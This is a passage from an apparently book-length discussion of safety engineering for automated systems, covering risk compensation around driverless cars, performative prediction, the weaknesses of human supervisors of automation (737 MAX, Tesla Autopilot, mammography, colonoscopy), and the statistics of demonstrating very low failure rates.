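Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hidden instruments recorded extremely hard braking more often in those taxis. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers also noted that their drivers cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. The drivers seemed to have responded to the extra safety by driving faster or less carefully.

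The psychologist Gerald Wilde used the study to support risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to a level they accept. O'Neill and Williams (1998) rejected the theory in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis: a rebuttal*, citing safety measures that had reduced injuries without changes in behaviour cancelling out the benefit.

The taxi study, which covered 747 accidents, was also too small to be conclusive. If the accidents were split about evenly between the two kinds of taxi, chance could have moved the ratio of their accidents by around 14 percent either way. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) used much larger US crash data and estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6 percent in cars, with almost no net effect on fatal ones. The taxi study could easily have missed a benefit of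 6 percent. Its observations of how people drove are more convincing than its accident count, and they support partial compensation better than the claim that people always cancel the whole gain.

### When a safer encounter means more injuries

Compensation matters for a safeguard because engineers usually test it per encounter. Suppose people step out in front of cars on some street 100 times a day, and each time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a collision. A safeguard cuts that chance fivefold, to 1 in 500,000. But people learn to trust the cars and step out ten times as often. The expected number of collisions goes from

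100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001 a day

to

1,000 × 1/500,000 = 0.002 a day.

The total risk has doubled, although every test of the safeguard would correctly show an 80 percent improvement per encounter. In general, if the safeguard divides the risk per encounter by s and people multiply the number of encounters by m, the total risk is multiplied by m/s, so the safeguard reduces it only if m is smaller than s.

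Waymo's record suggests that nothing like this doubling has happened with its cars so far. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and the 7 include any crashes caused by people stepping out more often. At the same risk per encounter, people would have had to step out about 13 times as often as they did for the total to reach the human level. If people already step out in front of Waymo's cars twice as often as in front of human drivers, each encounter must be about 27 times less likely to injure someone than one with a human driver.

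The record does not show how much people have changed their behaviour. Driverless cars are still a minority on most streets, so pedestrians who trust them must also watch for human drivers. Habits may change once nearly every car stops. People who get used to stepping out in front of driverless cars may also do it in front of human-driven ones. Any resulting collisions would count against human drivers and make driverless cars look better by comparison.

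The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive, partly because very cautious driving was disruptive on busy San Francisco streets. This fits Millard-Ball's account, though other drivers may have exploited the cars' caution more than pedestrians did.

Drivers behind a cautious car may not adapt enough to how it drives. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that in 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Perhaps those drivers did not expect the car to brake when it did. But human-driven cars get hit from behind too, so the count is only suggestive without a matched comparison.

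### Retraining on people the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account of models that change what they predict, in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of data. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people respond to a model with settings θ. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

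PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about an example z.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model might lead people to behave in ways that result in a lower loss.

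The condition under which repeated retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- ε is how strongly people respond. If the settings change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, which makes the best settings well defined.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change.

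If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point, multiplying the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If people respond more strongly than that, retraining may never settle.

For example, suppose a car's software predicts how many people per 1,000 will step out, and drives more cautiously when the prediction is higher. Two people per 1,000 would step out anyway, and each increase of 1 in the prediction leads another 0.5 per 1,000 to do so. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5. Starting from a prediction of 2, retraining gives 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and settles at 4. If each increase of 1 led another 1.2 per 1,000 to step out, the predictions would be 2, 4.4, 7.3, 10.7 and so on, until some limit outside the model stopped the growth.

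When the first sequence settles, the prediction is exact and twice as many people are stepping out as before. Stability means that the forecast matches people's behaviour, which may be more dangerous than before. An engineer who wants fewer injuries has to include injuries in the loss, along with the effect of the car's driving on people's behaviour.

The theorem does not directly cover the large neural networks in driverless cars, whose loss does not curve upward everywhere. It also assumes that people respond fully to each version before the next one arrives. Habits may take months to form, so people may still be reacting to an earlier version.

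### How much joint prediction and retraining can capture

People who build such systems reply that software can learn to predict the response too. Joint prediction does this for the next few seconds. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a simulated car that predicted how a human driver would react to each of its possible moves. At a junction, the car calculated that it could encourage the other driver to go first by backing up slightly, a move nobody had programmed.

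Retraining can handle slower changes in behaviour. If pedestrians in a city gradually become bolder, a large fleet will record thousands of examples to retrain on long before most of them have changed their habits. Human drivers adapt in much the same way, without a theory of equilibrium.

Updating the model works well for common behaviour that changes gradually. It works less well for rare behaviour, where a year of driving may supply one example, and for sudden changes, such as when a video shows people a new way to stop a driverless car. Each update also carries some risk, as the August 2025 release showed. Even if the model learns to predict that people will step out too close to the car, the car still will not be able to stop in time. Preventing these collisions requires lower speeds or barriers like those railways use.

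Both sides accept that people respond. They disagree about how strongly, and whether retraining can keep up.

Researchers could measure how people respond to driverless cars by placing cameras at the same crossings before and after the cars arrive, and at similar crossings in cities that do not have them yet. The cameras would record how often people step out and how much of a gap they leave, separately for driverless and human-driven cars. If encounters increased by a smaller factor than the risk per encounter fell, the safeguard would still reduce total harm. The collision count has to include human-driven cars, because people's new habits could cause collisions with them that no robotaxi company would record.

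An operator could also estimate the strength of the response directly by running a slightly more assertive version of its software, within agreed safety limits, in randomly chosen districts for several months. Leaving a version unchanged during that time would show how quickly its predictions went out of date. If its errors grew slowly and retraining removed them, the builders' reply would be right for that city and that density of cars. The operator would have to repeat the test as driverless cars became more common, because the answer could change.

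## Can a human supervisor catch what the software misses?

When designers cannot trust software to predict people, they often put a person in charge of it. A safety driver, a train operator or a radiologist is supposed to notice the software's mistakes and step in. But supervisors respond to a machine much as pedestrians do, and they may watch it less closely after seeing it work for a year.

### The hard cases without the practice

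*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of chemical plants and flight decks automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations without the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

Physical skill fades with disuse. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, without being able to tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

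Supervisors can also lose attention. In vigilance experiments, people watching a display on which almost nothing happens miss more signals as time passes, though they still catch many. Bainbridge cites these experiments to argue that nobody can keep watching a display like this for more than about half an hour, which is too strong. But the usual remedies are weak. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

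If the designers installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training.

### Four measured weaknesses

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right score 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists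 gave the wrong score in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, which is when a human check is most needed.

Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear too many alarms that require no action. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of alarm fatigue based on 210 hours of filmed care in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 87 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no response, compared with 99 percent on the ordinary ward. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. Some of that delay may come from workload, since sicker patients set off more alarms and also need more care. Responding more slowly may even be sensible, given how few alarms needed a response.

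Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car and take the wheel when prompted, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading beforehand raised the median from about 4.6 to 6.1 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour covers 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. People usually react faster in an emergency, but a driver can have their hands on the wheel without yet understanding the situation.

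The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight suspicious growths. In a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

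The study had no control group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the drop persisted after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the extra misses may have been mostly less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to be sure.

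If the drop is real, trials of such software could also overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the same doctors work with and without the software, a trial could show a gain of 6 points because they had become worse without it, even if the software made none of them better than before they started using it.

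### When the model improves and attention slips

Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 90 percent of the errors, so one error per 10,000 decisions gets through. The developers then make the model five times better. The supervisor, who now sees an error only once in 5,000 decisions, relaxes and catches only half of them. One error per 10,000 decisions still gets through.

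| Model's error rate | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 90% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who assumed the catch rate would stay at 90 percent would have expected 1 in 50,000 and been wrong by a factor of five.

These figures are invented, and attention may not decline that much. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. Tools became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the number of missed tools per picture still fell roughly twelvefold. This suggests that a better model should usually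 make the system safer, but by less than the engineer calculated. However, attention could decline more over months of watching a machine that almost never fails than it did in a laboratory session.

Supervisors also make mistakes of their own. If p is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the supervisor catches and f the share of correct answers the supervisor wrongly overrules, the remaining error rate is

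p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f.

With p at 1 in 5,000, c at 50 percent and f at 1 in 10,000, this comes to 2 in 10,000, the same as the model's rate with nobody watching. The operator's override on the train door belongs to the second term, which outweighed everything else in that case.

### Four seconds in the cockpit

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to catch software errors, but nobody had measured how often they would do so under realistic conditions. The airliner's new flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would recognize the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, as they would for similar faults.

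The NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing's simulator tests made the tail surface move by itself but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. In service, a bad reading from that sensor also shook the control column and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to find the one problem that mattered among several alarms. A US House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes an early simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

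Three airline crews encountered the fault on commercial flights. The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, had an extra pilot in the cockpit and recovered by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail surface. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Because Boeing expected pilots to cope with an MCAS failure within four seconds, it rated the failure as less severe. The lower rating helped to justify letting MCAS act on a single sensor, without a second sensor as a further safeguard.

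### Checking that the driver is watching

Many cars now have partial automation, which steers and brakes on highways while the driver supervises. Carmakers know that drivers' attention wanders, so they add software that checks whether the driver is watching.

Sensors cannot measure a driver's attention directly. The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. A resting hand may produce too little force to register, while a driver reading a message can pass the check by nudging the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver gives a better indication of attention because it can estimate where the head and eyes are turned, but a driver can look straight at a stopped car while thinking about something else.

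IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, having never used partial automation before. At the time, the car's Autopilot system relied only on steering torque to monitor drivers. The participants triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

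Drivers usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Around the reminders, however, drivers looked away more, took both hands off the wheel more and did other things more often. They had learned that a nudge of the wheel was enough to clear a reminder. An engineer who tracked only escalations would have missed this and concluded that supervision was improving.

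In a companion study of 29 Volvo drivers, those who used the latest version of the system were distracted more than 30 percent of the time. In an earlier Volvo study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the chance that a driver seemed disengaged had more than doubled by the end of a month's use. The participants were small groups of volunteers who knew that researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

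Cameras also have blind spots. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour, killing three people in total. In each case, the vehicle ahead had just swerved out of the way, but neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered.

In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. The monitoring software timed each look away from the road, but a brief glance forward reset the timer, so he could spend most of his time looking elsewhere. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, speeding through a work zone and probably using a phone. The NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. This was one of the better monitors. IIHS's *First partial driving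 automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* covers 14 systems, none of which met every requirement for driver monitoring, though Ford's came closest.

The crashes also show why a driver and an automatic brake are less independent than they seem. The Fords' emergency braking probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. During the hours when the car follows moving traffic well, drivers see no sign of that limit and learn to look away.

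### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the evidence behind the recall. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path, 13 of which were fatal.

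For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds to react. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or did not brake at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

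We cannot calculate how often Tesla drivers catch the software's mistakes from the regulator's figures, because they cover only crashes, where supervision failed. Nobody counted how often drivers took over in time. NHTSA adds that Tesla does not learn of every crash, even severe ones. The figures do rule out the explanation that hazards in these crashes usually appeared too suddenly for anyone to react.

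Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it made Autopilot easier to switch on correctly, increased monitoring just after activation and suspended drivers for a week if they kept abusing the system. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, had the update by January 2026. The report's count of installations does not measure how people drive after the update.

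NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes an inquiry the regulator opened in April 2024, after 20 crashes in updated cars, into whether the remedy worked. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency had also covered the camera in test cars and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency has apparently not announced a conclusion.

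A newer investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million Teslas with the company's more capable driving software. NHTSA suspects that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver. A driver who relies on that warning would be least prepared to take over when visibility is worst.

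IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation, which a driver must supervise, prevents collisions. Its president compared the technology to power windows, a convenience feature. Waymo's driverless cars, by contrast, crash far less often than human drivers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision, because Waymo's cars also have far better sensors and software. Still, these figures do not support the claim that a person in the driver's seat is what makes an automated car safe.

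### Where people and software do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

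This weakens the case for supervision as a safeguard, since supervisors increasingly watch models that outperform them. These results are not conclusive, though, because most of the experiments measured average performance on short tasks, and a supervisor who adds several trivial errors but prevents one fatal error would still be worth having. The experiments also ended in 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current models.

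Breast screening has since provided much larger tests with real patients, including the Swedish trial and a German study of routine screening. In the German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the model rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. About 4,000 of these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

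This reverses the usual roles, because the person does the task and the software checks it. The radiologist has to form a judgement before the alert appears, which should limit automation bias. Alerts came up for only 1.5 percent of the women screened with the software, and about 1 in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis, so they were rare enough to take seriously. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, and the researchers could only adjust for that statistically. The German and Swedish studies both show that software helps radiologists, but neither had a group in which the model decided alone, so they can't show how much the radiologists add.

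Keeping the person active may not preserve skill either. The Polish doctors still steered the instrument and looked for growths themselves, but their detection rate without the software fell. Their software differed in marking growths on the screen while they searched, so they may have learned to wait for the marks. It would be worth testing whether hiding the marks until the doctor has finished looking prevents the decline.

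Cars can be redesigned in a similar way. In Tesla's Autopilot, adjusting the steering switched off the automatic steering, which discouraged drivers from taking part. Other cars let the driver steer a little within the lane while the system stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers of such cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This was a survey, and drivers may act differently at the end of a long drive.

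### When supervision earns credit

To count a supervisor as a safeguard, an engineer needs to know what share of the model's mistakes the supervisor catches in ordinary working conditions, after the novelty has worn off. Measuring this from real mistakes is slow. If a supervisor reviews 500 decisions a day and the model makes one mistake in every 5,000, the supervisor will take about 300 working days to encounter 30 mistakes.

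A simpler idea is to look for operators who accept everything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance, as part of a method for finding failures in the interaction between people and machines. Such monitoring is not very informative when the model is good. A perfect supervisor of that same model would accept 99.98 percent of its answers, and one who never looked would accept 100 percent. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about 15,000 decisions without a rejection.

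Planting known errors is faster. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. As with any second safeguard, catching all of 30 planted errors supports a claim of a tenfold reduction in errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, because an obvious fake is easier to catch. Planting errors can also change how people work. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, but frequent tests may also make people more alert. Either way, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

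Testers cannot plant errors in a car on a public road, so they have to test supervisors in simulators and on closed tracks. As the 737 MAX showed, these tests should use ordinary crews instead of test pilots and reproduce both the underlying fault and every alarm it would set off. The result should be a range of response times to compare with the time available, because an average of four seconds is little use if the machine allows five seconds but a quarter of the crews need ten.

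The engineer also has to count the correct answers that supervisors overrule, and then compare how well the software performs with and without a supervisor. In breast screening, researchers could do this without risk to anyone by using stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they know. For a train door, the pressure sensor would have to keep working throughout the comparison.

Without such measurements, the cautious choice is to assume in the calculation that the supervisor catches no errors, even if there are good reasons to keep one. The supervisor also needs to be tested again after a large improvement in the model, because the old measurements no longer apply once the supervisor sees fewer errors and gets less practice at catching them.

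## How small a remaining risk can be shown, and who accepts it

The failure rates in the train-door example are fictional. To get real ones, a railway would have to run tests and count failures, and showing a lower rate takes more tests. A technician can check a pressure sensor in a few days. For an aircraft's flight controls or a new driving system, the tests can take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Somebody then has to decide whether to go ahead without them.

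### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a part fails with probability p each time it has to work, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is high, a long run of successes is unlikely. Engineers therefore find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, and rule out anything higher. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

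p ≈ 3/n.

If a pressure sensor stops the door on a dummy 3,000 times out of 3,000, the railway can be 95 percent confident that the sensor fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the whole door meets its total risk of 1.1 in 10,000 is harder, because the railway would need about 27,000 occasions when somebody stood in the doorway and the door trapped nobody. If the door trapped somebody once along the way, the railway would need about 43,000 occasions in total.

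*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

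The rule also assumes independent trials, which is doubtful on the road. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers the case where an assessor doubts this assumption. A thousand miles up and down the same dry street are much weaker evidence than a thousand miles in different places. If only one mile in ten presents the software with anything new, the effective n is a tenth of the miles driven, and the upper limit on the failure rate is ten times higher.

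### A billion hours

A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even if a system meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from that system alone, and each aircraft has several critical systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini also mention a safety processor for urban trains with a target a thousand times stricter.

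Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years.

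Testing tends to reveal the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

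The time needed to test a system depends greatly on how often it has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated this time for the same target, assuming each test took a tenth of a second. It came to 1.14 million years for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second and 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, though they warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input. This is another argument for keeping the last barrier simple and separate, because engineers can test an emergency stop that acts a few times a year far more thoroughly than the software that steers all day.

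### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
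|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than human drivers, if the test contains no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car is better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row allows for events during the test and gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of 100 cars, which they believed was larger than any then in existence, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing a product.

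Fleets have since grown enough to change part of that conclusion. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 161 million miles would take about ten months, 275 million less than a year and a half, and 11 billion 55 years. A large operator can therefore measure its injury rate well, but not a modest reduction in its death rate. It also has to carry passengers while it collects this evidence, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show beforehand.

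The safer a car is, the longer it takes to measure its safety, because accidents are rarer. The human benchmark also changes over time. US drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car with the same death rate would have been much less safe than human drivers by 2013.

### What engineers knew beforehand

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. An engineer usually knows more, such as how the developer's earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply.

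Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. The engineer states one thing that he or she can defend, for example "I am 80 percent confident that the rate is below this level", and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Let θ be that prior confidence, ε the low rate it refers to and p the rate the engineer needs to stay under. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly ε if the engineer is right and just above p if not. After n trials without failure, the probability that the system meets its target is then at least

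θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to road deaths. The prior belief is that the car causes at most a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do.

| Prior confidence | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | None |

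*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point more hopefully, that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary mileage to a feasible level. But in the last row the prior belief has replaced the test, so the claim depends on where that belief came from. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of the usual sources. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight that is 90 percent, which is far too low to support a claim of one in a billion.

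### New software and new cities

An update creates a slightly different system, and the old record belongs to the previous one. Suppose years of operation have shown that a machine fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers then fix a minor fault, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a new one that causes a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million per hour,

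which is as much as the whole of the old risk. Waymo's release of August 2025, after which its cars began to pass stopped school buses, shows that this can happen.

A short retest of 3,000 hours without a failure cuts the added risk by a factor of about 20, because the machine would have only a 5 percent chance of passing if the new fault existed. The retest hardly helps with a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each release would drive around 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage alone would support only an upper limit on the death rate of about 16 times the human rate. Any stronger claim about the new release has to assume that it is not much worse than the last one.

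Moving an unchanged system to a new setting has a similar effect, because a failure rate depends on what the system encounters. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimate how much of the old evidence still applies. In their example, a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter starts driving there in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of the winter scenarios and 9 percent of the summer ones, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

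On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 summer ones. More winter driving added less and less, partly because it could not remove the doubt about whether summer was safer. The inputs are illustrative, and they favour reuse because the car and software stay the same and the move is from a harder season to an easier one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A company that moved from Phoenix to a snowy city with a new software release would have less reason to count its old miles.

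### What simulation and recorded data add

A computer can simulate billions of miles in the time a fleet takes to drive a few million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. But they pointed out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software is trustworthy, including the part that checks whether each result is correct. He et al. likewise warn that simulation can severely underestimate risk when it differs from the real world. For example, if no simulated driver brakes harder than the programmers expected, even ten billion simulated miles provide no evidence about real drivers who do.

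Simulation is better for comparing two versions of the software, or for repeating a rare event thousands of times once somebody has seen it. Real driving is still necessary to find out how often the event happens.

Even records of real driving can leave it unclear whether a safety monitor helped. If the monitor stops a car and nobody is hurt, the stop may have prevented a collision or may have been needless, and the log cannot show what would have happened if the car had kept going. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts reconstruct that missing outcome with a simulation, so the doubts about simulation apply here too.

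Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that record a monitor's errors but not their type. In their worked example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with four errors: two false alarms and two missed dangers. An engineer who sees only the total can't tell whether the monitor caused four needless stops, missed four dangers, or did some of each. The paper proves that even cautious attempts to allow for the missing detail can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of each error is probably cheaper than driving the extra miles.

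### Fog at dawn

A clean overall record can still include conditions in which the system works badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose counting successes and failures separately for each situation. They divide a system's operational design domain by things such as weather and time of day. For each combination they estimate how often a model succeeds, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

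estimated success rate = (successes + 1)/(trials + 2).

The method uses an uncertainty score of 2/(trials + 2), which is close to 1 when there is almost no data and shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the car cannot tell which situation it is in, the method divides the result of a trial among the possible situations according to their probability. For example, a failure when rain is 80 percent likely counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

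The table shows what happened when they applied this to a standard object detector and counted the people it found in 10,000 street pictures.

| Situation | People in the pictures | People found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
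| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

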